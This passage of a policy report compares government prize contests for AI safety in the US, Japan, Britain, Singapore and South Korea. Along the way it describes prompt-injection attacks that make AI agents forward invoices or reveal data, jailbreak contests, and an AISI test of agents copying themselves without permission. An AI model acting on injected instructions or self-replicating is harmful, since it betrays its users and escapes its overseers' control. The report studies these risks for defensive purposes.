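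The author proposes spending much more on designing the rules and, where a precise target is impossible, using judges whom entrants trust. Prizes for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, might avoid the problem. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to persuade a judge. However, the proof is only as good as the specification, so a program proven never to crash could still send a patient's records to the wrong hospital.

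A commenter on Delaney's essay suggested judging work in hindsight. Ten juries, one each year for the next decade, would each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. Doing this for ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion. Later juries would know which ideas had lasted, so a flashy but useless project might win once but probably wouldn't keep winning. But a researcher could wait a decade for the money, which would make it even harder to pay for the work.

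### Getting access to closed models

Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash is more likely to motivate them. But outsiders usually can't look inside the companies' models.

Kraprayoon proposes to attract companies to the consortium by offering them government-funded researchers to work on their problems, early access to the results and a share of the intellectual property. Companies could also put patents in a common pool and license them through a single agreement. These incentives might persuade a company that wants to sell AI to banks or hospitals, which need evidence that the AI is secure, but they would be less persuasive to a company worried about leaks or embarrassing discoveries.

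Under a private prize announced in October 2026, the charity SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-government organisations that get leading AI companies to help inspect each other's safety before they release new models, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival company to provide experts and computing power. The investor Jaan Tallinn is contributing at least $5 million.

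Recruiting inspectors from rival companies is a clever way to get expertise, since hardly anyone understands a leading model better than the people who build its competitors. The company under inspection would still have to agree, and it might be reluctant to show a rival its unreleased work. The prize money is also small for such companies, so the auditor would probably have to persuade them that the benefits of each other's safety outweigh the risk of sharing a few secrets.

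## Comparable challenges in the United Kingdom and allied countries

Japan's government has already run a cash contest on AI safety, while the American bills are still in committee. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Japan awarded ¥215 million (about $1.4 million at 150 yen to the dollar) to ten companies and universities for technology that reduces the risks of generative AI. Britain has put more money into AI safety research, but nearly all of it as grants, some of them called "challenges".

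### Japan's contest on the risks of generative AI

The safety contest was part of GENIAC-PRIZE, which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and its research funding agency, NEDO, launched on May 9, 2025. METI and NEDO's overview, *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要*, lists three prize areas: ¥350 million for AI agents for manufacturing and customer support, ¥210 million for AI that helps officials examine applications, and ¥220 million for safety.

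In its rules for the safety theme, NEDO asked each entrant to choose any risk from generative AI and offer a technology that reduces it. NEDO's examples included biased answers, false statements, decisions that nobody can explain and attacks that corrupt a model's training data. It also welcomed new ways to test a model's safety and tools for recognising AI-generated material.

The US homeland security bill fixes two subjects in advance, whereas NEDO left the subject open on the grounds that nobody has a complete list of the risks. A hospital or a phone company that uses AI every day may well notice a danger that officials would miss. The drawback of an open subject is that the judges have to compare solutions to unrelated problems, such as a copyright checker and a defence against hijacked AI agents.

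In NEDO's optional trial round in the summer of 2025, entrants had to demonstrate a prototype, and the best were to receive at least ¥5 million each. For the final, they had to supply a working product that any qualified person could test during the judging period. They also had to evaluate the product by a method of their own, and the judges assessed both the method and the results. Entrants had to describe the problems they hadn't solved and any new risks their technology might create. More contests should copy that last rule, because an entrant usually knows a product's weaknesses better than a judge who uses it briefly.

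The eight judges included a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute, several academics, a lawyer and company executives. In the final they gave particular weight to whether the technology worked and whether the public would benefit. NEDO publishes entries by default. Entrants could ask to keep parts secret, but openness counted towards their score.

Anyone who won money in the trial round had to enter the final or pay it back. The judges chose eight entrants, and seven received ¥5 million each, about $33,000. The eighth, AquaAge, which had built a decoy chatbot to absorb attempts to trick a model over several messages, decided not to continue and received nothing. The award was small for a company, but it came six months before the final, when a university group might have needed it most.

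The trial round was a poor guide to the final, because three of the six winners hadn't won anything in the trial. NEDO let newcomers and unsuccessful entrants join the final, so a team whose prototype was weak in July could still enter a good product in December.

### What the winners built

The final prizes are in NEDO's list of winners, *「GENIAC-PRIZE」 受賞者一覧*. The results come from the entrants' own summaries, collected in NEDO's *本事業の提案内容*.

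| Prize | Winner | Product | Result the winner reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥70 million | NTT West | Records that trace AI-generated voices to approved recordings | Detected all altered files, with no false alarms |
| ¥50 million | NTT Docomo Business | A filter for Japanese-language chatbots | F1 score of 0.88 to 0.90 |
| ¥30 million | Trend Micro | Checks on the actions of AI agents | Detected 99.3% of attacks in public data sets |
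| ¥10 million | Another Star | A platform where vetted AI agents can work together | No figures |
| ¥10 million | IPconnect | A copyright checker for AI-generated images | 94% correct on 100 prompts |
| ¥10 million | Layer8 | An AI agent that attacks websites to find flaws | Solved 84.1% of about 270 exercises |

NTT West's system is for voice actors and others whose voices AI can imitate. After an actor approves a set of recordings, the system stores records that link those recordings to the AI model trained on them and to each audio file the model produces, so buyers can check that a file's origin is authorised.

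The perfect score is not very impressive, because standard cryptography can already detect a single-bit change in a file. It is much harder to stop a fraudster who clones a voice with other software and never registers anything. NTT West's system could show that the fraudster's file has no record, but ordinary phone calls have no record either. The better evidence for the system is that the company put it into commercial use in October 2025 and persuaded well-known performers to take part.

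NTT Docomo Business built a filter that checks what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. The company reports that its filter beat existing services on several data sets, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The usefulness of such a filter depends on how common harmful messages are. If half the messages in a test are harmful, a filter with the scores above would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If only one message in 100 is harmful in a real office, then for every 10,000 messages the filter would catch 90 harmful ones and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones, and employees would soon learn to ignore it. NTT Docomo Business partly tested for this problem and found that people using the filter worked as quickly and accurately as people without it.

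Trend Micro's entry is the closest to the adversarial robustness prizes proposed in the United States. An AI agent that summarises someone's email might come across a hidden instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger. In Trend Micro's system, a second AI model checks each action the agent is about to take against the user's request. Forwarding invoices isn't part of writing a summary, so the system blocks it.

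The 99.3% figure comes from two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and BIPIA. It may not hold against attackers who adapt, as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Trend Micro's summary gives no false-alarm rate.

The judges may still have chosen well, since they could also try the products themselves. But each entrant tested its product on different material, so nobody can use the published figures to rank the entries. Trend Micro, Another Star and two of the trial-round winners, ChillStack and RAYVEN, all worked on the security of AI agents. NEDO could have made at least these entries comparable by giving all four the same secret attacks and the same harmless tasks.

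All entrants in the patent theme had the same task, and Japan's Patent Office was to judge how well each system found earlier documents that matched a patent application. NEDO lists no first, second or third prize for that theme, only four special awards of ¥2.5 million each. It therefore paid out ¥10 million of the ¥210 million purse, compared with ¥215 million of ¥220 million for safety. The safety entries may have been better, but it is also easier to do well on a test of one's own choosing.

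### Interpretability in the Japanese contest

No prize in the final went to work mainly about interpretability, although NEDO had listed unexplained decisions among its example risks and several entrants chose that problem.

One of them, Genshi AI, worked on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It looked for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model was writing. Adding the pattern for "cat" made words about cats appear about ten times as often, and subtracting it made them disappear. With a similar pattern for the Japanese language, the model answered all 14 test questions in Japanese, although the questions were in various languages.

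This is good evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes, but much weaker evidence that the method makes a model safer. "Cat" is a simpler concept than "deception", and nobody knows whether deception has a single pattern to subtract. A panel that cares most about proven effectiveness will probably prefer a working filter to research like this. An agency that wants progress on interpretability should therefore offer a separate prize for it, as the homeland security bill would, or fund it with grants.

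### Evaluating Japan's prize programme

GENIAC-PRIZE is part of a wider NEDO prize programme that began in fiscal 2023. A panel of outside experts assessed the programme's first two years in NEDO's interim evaluation, *「ＮＥＤＯ懸賞金活用型プログラム」中間制度評価報告書* (2025). The report covers three earlier contests, on satellite data, the collection of used lithium batteries, and software that interprets signals from the body. In total, 175 teams or individuals registered, 118 submitted entries and 29 won prizes.

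The experts liked the programme. It reached start-ups and students who had never worked with NEDO, partly because prizes fall outside Japan's law on subsidies and NEDO doesn't have to audit how winners spend their money. Some early winners had already moved on to joint research or products.

Their criticisms are more useful for anyone designing a prize. One of NEDO's measures of value for money divides total research and development spending by the cost of the programme, which treats spending as a benefit when it is a cost. If a contest costs ¥100 million and ten teams spend ¥20 million each, the ratio is 2. If ten more teams each spend the same amount on an idea that has already failed, the ratio rises to 4, though nobody has learned anything new.

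NEDO also aims for contests to lead to "joint research and the like" within two years. It counts confidentiality agreements towards this, although companies can sign these before serious talks begin. One expert wrote that nobody could judge whether the programme had met its targets without comparing it to ordinary research contracts and subsidies. American auditors would face the same problem under the Future of AI Innovation Act.

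The evaluation came out before NEDO awarded any of the safety prizes, so it can't show whether they worked. NEDO plans another evaluation in fiscal 2028. By then, evaluators should be able to find out how many companies use the winning products and whether the products have stopped any real attacks.

### What Japan did next

More than 200 companies entered the first GENIAC-PRIZE across all its themes, according to a NEDO flyer (2026). METI launched a second contest in May 2026 but dropped the safety theme. *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (METI, 2026) describes two new themes with up to ¥630 million in prizes. One is for using AI to relieve shortages of essential workers, and the other is for students who build open-source models for robots and other machines. METI will also give the students up to ¥400 million worth of computing.

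NEDO has a separate contest planned on secure software. In March 2026, NEDO (2026) sought a contractor to run it until fiscal 2028, along with a second contest on protecting blockchains from quantum computers. The software contest has three themes:

- new security products that use AI;
- better use of software bills of materials, which list all the components in a program;
- tools that help companies follow NIST's secure development framework.

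The second theme would be fairly easy to judge. An organiser could build a program from 400 known components, give it to each entrant's tool and count how many components the tool identified correctly. When a flaw turned up in one component, the organiser could measure how long the tool took to find every program containing that component. The third theme is harder to judge, because a tool that looks good in a demonstration may annoy programmers so much that they stop using it after a month.

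NEDO told the contractor to look for numerical targets wherever possible and to explain its reasons for using any qualitative ones. The contractor must also consider whether each topic suits a prize better than an ordinary research contract. Numerical targets might have made the safety contest's results easier to compare.

The planning documents also explain why the government wants a prize. Japanese customers prefer security products with a track record, so a new company can't make the first sale it needs to build one. A prize could help by showing that outside experts have tested the product. NEDO also describes a wider policy in which government bodies would try out promising products themselves. A first government customer is probably worth more to a start-up than the prize.

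### Britain's Manchester Prize

The Manchester Prize is Britain's best-known government prize for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds it, and the prize organiser Challenge Works runs it. DSIT plans to award the prize every year for a decade, according to its *Manchester Prize* (2026). Each year's winner receives £1 million.

Neither of the first two rounds of the Manchester Prize was about AI safety. The first ran from December 2023 to March 2025 and sought AI for energy, environment and infrastructure. It paid out £2 million in two phases, according to the prize's website, and Polaron, a company that uses AI to develop materials, won the £1 million top prize. The second was about clean energy, and DSIT offered £100,000 to each of ten finalists before the judges picked a winner. DSIT had planned to name the winner in early 2026 but did so in July.

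Safety and ethics together make up only one of the five judging criteria listed in DSIT's *Manchester Prize* (2023). The others are innovation, impact, long-term viability and feasibility. The prize also encourages entrants to make technical advances in areas such as interpretability and measuring a model's uncertainty. A team that forecasts wind farm output might therefore get credit for showing engineers why a forecast changed. This could make the forecasting system more trustworthy, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone understand a chatbot.

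The format would suit a safety round well. Finalists get enough money to pay a researcher for about a year, and DSIT's *Manchester Prize* also gives each one up to £60,000 of computing in the second round. A safety round with ten finalists and a winner would cost £2 million in cash and up to £600,000 in computing. At $1.30 to the pound, the cash is $2.6 million, slightly more than the US homeland security bill would provide for two contests in an average year.

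DSIT could easily choose a safety theme for one of the eight remaining rounds, but it would have to write a much more precise test. Judges can use the present criteria to compare a battery company with a grid operator by how much good each would do, but not to determine which of two chatbots is harder to trick.

### The AI Security Institute's bounty

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, has come closer to paying prizes for safety work. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it offered a bounty for new tests of AI systems that act on their own. Such a test might record how far an agent gets when told to copy itself to another computer without permission.

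AISI also wanted to license agent scaffolding, which is software that lets an AI model use tools and work through long tasks. AISI needs good scaffolding for its tests because a model with poor scaffolding may fail a dangerous task it could otherwise complete, making it look safer than it is.

The bounty was partly a prize and partly a purchase. Applicants first submitted an idea, and AISI promised to pay successful applicants. This kept people from spending weeks on a test that AISI didn't want, but AISI had to judge many ideas from a description. Interest was higher than AISI expected, and AISI extended the deadline to December 14.

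For tests of AI models, this compromise is probably better than a pure prize. A good test has to run on the tester's computers, avoid duplicating existing tests and stay secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. An organisation can arrange this much more easily with a selected applicant than with hundreds of competitors.

AISI has also backed a true contest, a 2025 public competition run by the American company Gray Swan that offered cash to people who could trick AI agents into breaking their rules. Judging was simpler than in Japan because each attack had a specific goal. If an agent was supposed to keep a customer's address secret, for example, the attacker succeeded only if the agent revealed it. The money went to attackers rather than to people who made agents safer, but developers can use the successful attacks to improve their defences.

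### British grants with the name "challenge"

AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is a grant scheme. It has £5 million for research on subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge also paid grants, to teams working on bias in AI systems. AISI's Alignment Project pays grants too. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and backing from several companies and charities. That September, DSIT announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, meant to help develop new ways of testing AI.

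The government's deepfake detection challenges are harder to classify. They bring companies, researchers and officials together to develop and test tools that recognise fake images, video and audio. This makes them more like a technical exercise than a contest for large prize money. However, they test several tools on the same material, which Japan's safety contest did not do.

Someone who counts the Challenge Fund as a prize might wrongly conclude that Britain has tried paying for results and has evidence of how well this works.

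### ARIA's planned arena for AI agents

Britain's most ambitious plan for a security contest comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and has a similar role to DARPA. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million for technology that would let AI agents deal with each other securely on people's behalf. The programme's central component, the Scaling Trust Arena, would hold open competitions with a "multi-million pound prize pool".

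The Arena would be a real place in Britain with a small economy run by AI agents. The agents would trade, make payments, operate machines and sell products to people. Other participants would try to exploit them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes the Arena as a "live adversarial environment" meant to measure agents' security and push developers to improve it.

For example, an agent might run a shop that prints phone cases. To buy plastic, it has to agree a price with a supplier's agent and send the money. A hostile agent could pose as the supplier and give a false account number, or persuade the shop's agent to reveal the most it would pay.

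ARIA wants to evaluate agents on both task performance and security, so the organisers will have to decide how much each counts. Suppose one agent makes £10,000 and leaks its owner's bank details once, while another makes £6,000 and leaks nothing. If the penalty for a leak is £1,000, the first agent wins by £9,000 to £6,000. If the penalty is £5,000, the second wins by £6,000 to £5,000. Neither penalty is obviously right, and teams would design very different agents depending on the choice.

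A live contest lets attackers adapt to each defence, but it also makes an agent's score depend on who else enters, so a mediocre defence may do well against weak attackers. ARIA wants the Arena to track progress over time, so it will probably need some attackers that stay the same from one contest to the next.

In answers to applicants' questions, ARIA wrote that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals with too much focus on safety would be at a disadvantage. It referred them to Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes, which funds research on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Developers could still learn a good deal from the Arena about resisting manipulation, which is a large part of adversarial robustness.

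Grants fund most of the programme's other work. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million per team for open-source tools and basic research, with projects lasting 3 to 18 months. A university could use a grant to develop a secure way for agents to negotiate, then test it in the Arena.

The Arena was still a plan in the first half of 2026, when ARIA was looking for a partner to build it and help design the challenges and scoring. If it opens on the scale ARIA describes, even a £2 million prize pool would be roughly twice what Japan awarded for safety.

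### Singapore and South Korea

In 2024, the national programme AI Singapore and a government-backed cybersecurity office launched the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs. In the first part, teams built software that automatically tricks language models into giving harmful answers. The second part was about defending the models. Running the attack contest first gave the organisers new attacks for judging the defences.

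South Korea's science ministry held a shorter, two-day event in Seoul in April 2024, where about 1,000 people tried to get harmful or false answers from Korean companies' chatbots. An event this short can find many flaws cheaply, but it leaves no time to develop and test a solution.

### Whether a contest needs a new law

Japan's safety contest relies on existing law. NEDO runs it under the act that governs the agency and pays winners under the Civil Code's rules for publicly advertised rewards. The money comes from METI's operating grant to NEDO, according to the programme's plan for fiscal 2025, *２０２５年度実施方針*.

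That plan, from February 2025, listed AI safety as one of nine possible topics. NEDO opened the contest three months later and announced the final winners in March 2026, about 13 months after the plan. The homeland security bill in the US Congress has been in committee for almost as long.

Section 24 already lets American agencies do much the same thing as Japanese agencies. The Federal Trade Commission named the winners of its voice cloning contest about five months after announcing it, although it judged only written ideas. DARPA also launched the AI Cyber Challenge without waiting for a new law. By contrast, Congress ordered the Pentagon to hold a watermarking contest, and there is no clear public sign that it ever began.

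The bigger difference is that NEDO has a standing budget for prizes and picks new topics each year. It set aside ¥600 million for its 2023 topics and, in fiscal 2025 alone, ¥2.6 billion for its 2025 topics. NEDO officials planning a contest don't have to find donors or take money from another project, as officials at an American agency without such a budget would.

Running a contest is expensive in Japan too. NEDO normally allows about ¥300 million a year for the contractor that runs each topic, which is more than all the prize money for safety. It may have saved some money by having one company, Boston Consulting Group, run all the GENIAC-PRIZE themes. The outside experts warned that a contest's quality depends heavily on the contractor, and said NEDO should make sure it keeps the knowledge when the contractor leaves.

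Japan's entry rules are no more generous than America's. The safety theme was open only to companies, universities and other organisations in Japan, so a student couldn't enter alone. Entrants could, however, build on foreign AI models. NEDO's general rules also let it admit foreign entrants to a contest if that would benefit Japan. A similar option would be useful for American agencies.

Britain didn't need a special law for the Manchester Prize either, and it has promised the prize money for ten years. But it used the first two rounds for subjects other than AI safety. A government with the money and the power to offer a safety prize may prefer to fund cleaner energy or more productive factories, where voters can see the benefits more easily.

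A flexible budget therefore gets contests started quickly but doesn't protect any particular subject. METI, for example, dropped safety after one year. The homeland security bill would guarantee contests on interpretability and robustness but not the money to hold them. Congress could avoid both problems by giving one agency an annual prize budget and requiring it to spend a fixed share on AI safety. A share of $3 million a year would fund a contest about the size of one round of the Manchester Prize.
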